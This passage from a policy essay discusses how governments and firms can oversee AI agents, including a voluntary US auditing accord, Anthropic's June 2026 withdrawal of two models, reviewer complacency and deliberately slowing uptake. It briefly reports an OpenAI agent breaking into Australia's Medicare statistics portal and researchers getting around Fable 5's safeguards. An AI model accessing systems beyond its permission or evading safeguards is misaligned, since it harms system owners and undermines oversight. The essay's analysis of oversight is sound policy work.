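In the United States, the equivalent arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. On December 3 they set deadlines of December 31 for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, and January 31, 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls, according to a Reuters story also published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

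The deadlines are soon enough to matter even if uptake is sudden. But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the government can't fine a company under it for missing a deadline. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the one for the standards. Until the standards exist, two auditors could look at the same controls and reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller step than completing an audit or fixing the problems it finds.

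Inspecting models leaves a large gap, because an inspector who tests a model in a laboratory can't discover that a hospital has given its agent access to the wrong records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI causes harm when someone deploys it, which gives organizations and policymakers many points at which to act. That is true of the hospital's mistake, but less true of failures inside AI companies. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal before any customer had deployed it. Inspectors therefore need to examine both the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them.

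### Switching off two models in June 2026

Most firms use the best models over the internet, and those models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can therefore withdraw a model from every customer at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners |
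| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | It receives a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models, and disables them for all customers |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The government's order to withdraw the models covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it had to suspend access for all of them. Weyl and colleagues say that cutting off access took only hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

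This was far faster than passing a law, and it worked even though few people outside the government knew why it had acted. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and said they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the suspension did little to reduce the danger.

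The two models had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that firms had relied on for years would be much harder. Suppose the firm with 10,000 tasks a day loses its agents, and a clerk takes ten minutes to do a task by hand. The firm would need 208 clerks the next morning, and it has 19 reviewers. Governments may therefore become less willing to switch off a model as more firms depend on it, even if the danger stays the same.

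Firms can keep this option open by making sure a second company's model can take over. That protects them if one model has a fault, but not if most models share it. No one can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. If such models became good enough to serve as drop-in agents, this form of control would cover only part of the market.

### What gradual uptake can hide

Gradual uptake gives governments and firms time to train reviewers and learn from early failures, but it can also spread agents across many small deployments that nobody surveys. Over fifteen years, 200,000 small firms might each connect agents to different software, write their own instructions and keep old versions running because they still work. A regulator inspecting 2,000 firms a year would reach each one about once every 100 years, and the faults it found at one firm might not exist at others.

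If the same firms all bought one of three drop-in agents within two years, the regulator could examine three products instead, but a fault it missed would be in tens of thousands of firms at once. Gradual uptake makes a single disaster less likely to affect everyone, though it also makes it harder for the regulator to know what everyone is using.

A firm can't review the work of agents it doesn't know it has. Such hidden deployments probably exist already, since some workers seem to use AI at firms that report no use of it.

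Years without a serious failure can also make people careless. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on people who supervise automated systems and concluded in 2010 that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that practice alone doesn't prevent it. Rare errors are hard to see, too. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of agents' work could have a similar problem, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives them less practice at finding them.

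A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If an accounts department adds 100 faulty invoices to a month's work and reviewers catch 70, the manager learns that they miss about 30% of such errors, so a clean report may hide real ones. This costs little and works under either pattern, but a department that has gone five years without a known problem may see no reason to start.

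### Slowing sudden uptake on purpose

Sudden uptake would be less dangerous if someone could slow it down. How a government could do that depends on the work. Utah had to set aside a state rule before Nolla's system could prescribe anything, so regulators there can slow agents by granting fewer exceptions. No comparable rule stops a firm from letting an agent process invoices, so a government that wanted to slow that would have to pass a law or find an existing power it could use.

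AI companies could act sooner by limiting how many tasks each customer's agents may do, releasing a new agent to a few industries first, or leaving it switched off until an administrator allows it, as OpenAI did with Astra for large business customers. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic has since called for regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers. This would protect Anthropic from being held back while others continue, but a slowdown would work only if it applied to all of them.

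An order by one country is less effective if firms elsewhere keep using agents and take business from that country's firms. A firm that slows its own adoption of agents has the same problem on a smaller scale, unless its customers or insurers value the extra checking enough to pay for it.

The main cost of slowing deployment is the value of the work agents would otherwise have done. Suppose uptake would rise evenly from 10% to 90% in two years, but a government limits its growth to 50% a year so that reviewers can keep up. The rise then takes 5.4 years. If agents would be worth $100 billion a year at their eventual level of use, the delay costs about $210 billion. It is worthwhile only if unsupervised agents would probably have done more damage than that. This seems unlikely for acne creams or invoices, but more plausible for bank payments or power grids, where one error can spread to other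 organizations before anyone corrects it.

The government could therefore slow agents in those areas and leave the rest alone, but only if it could tell which agents were working there. In June, Anthropic had to disable two models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate one group of customers from another. A developer that can't tell whether an agent is running a payment system or drafting advertisements would likewise have to choose between restricting every agent and restricting none. Another reason to require separate agent accounts and activity records early is that they would allow more selective restrictions.

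Slowing deployment may also be unnecessary where lighter review is justified. If the number of reviewers grows by half each year and each reviewer can safely cover twice as many tasks as the year before, oversight capacity triples annually and grows ninefold in two years, enough to match sudden uptake. Human review per task would have to fall fourfold over that period, far less than the twentyfold reduction that Utah plans for a single product. A period of full review would first have to show that lighter review is safe, and a temporary limit on the agents' use would give reviewers time to complete it.
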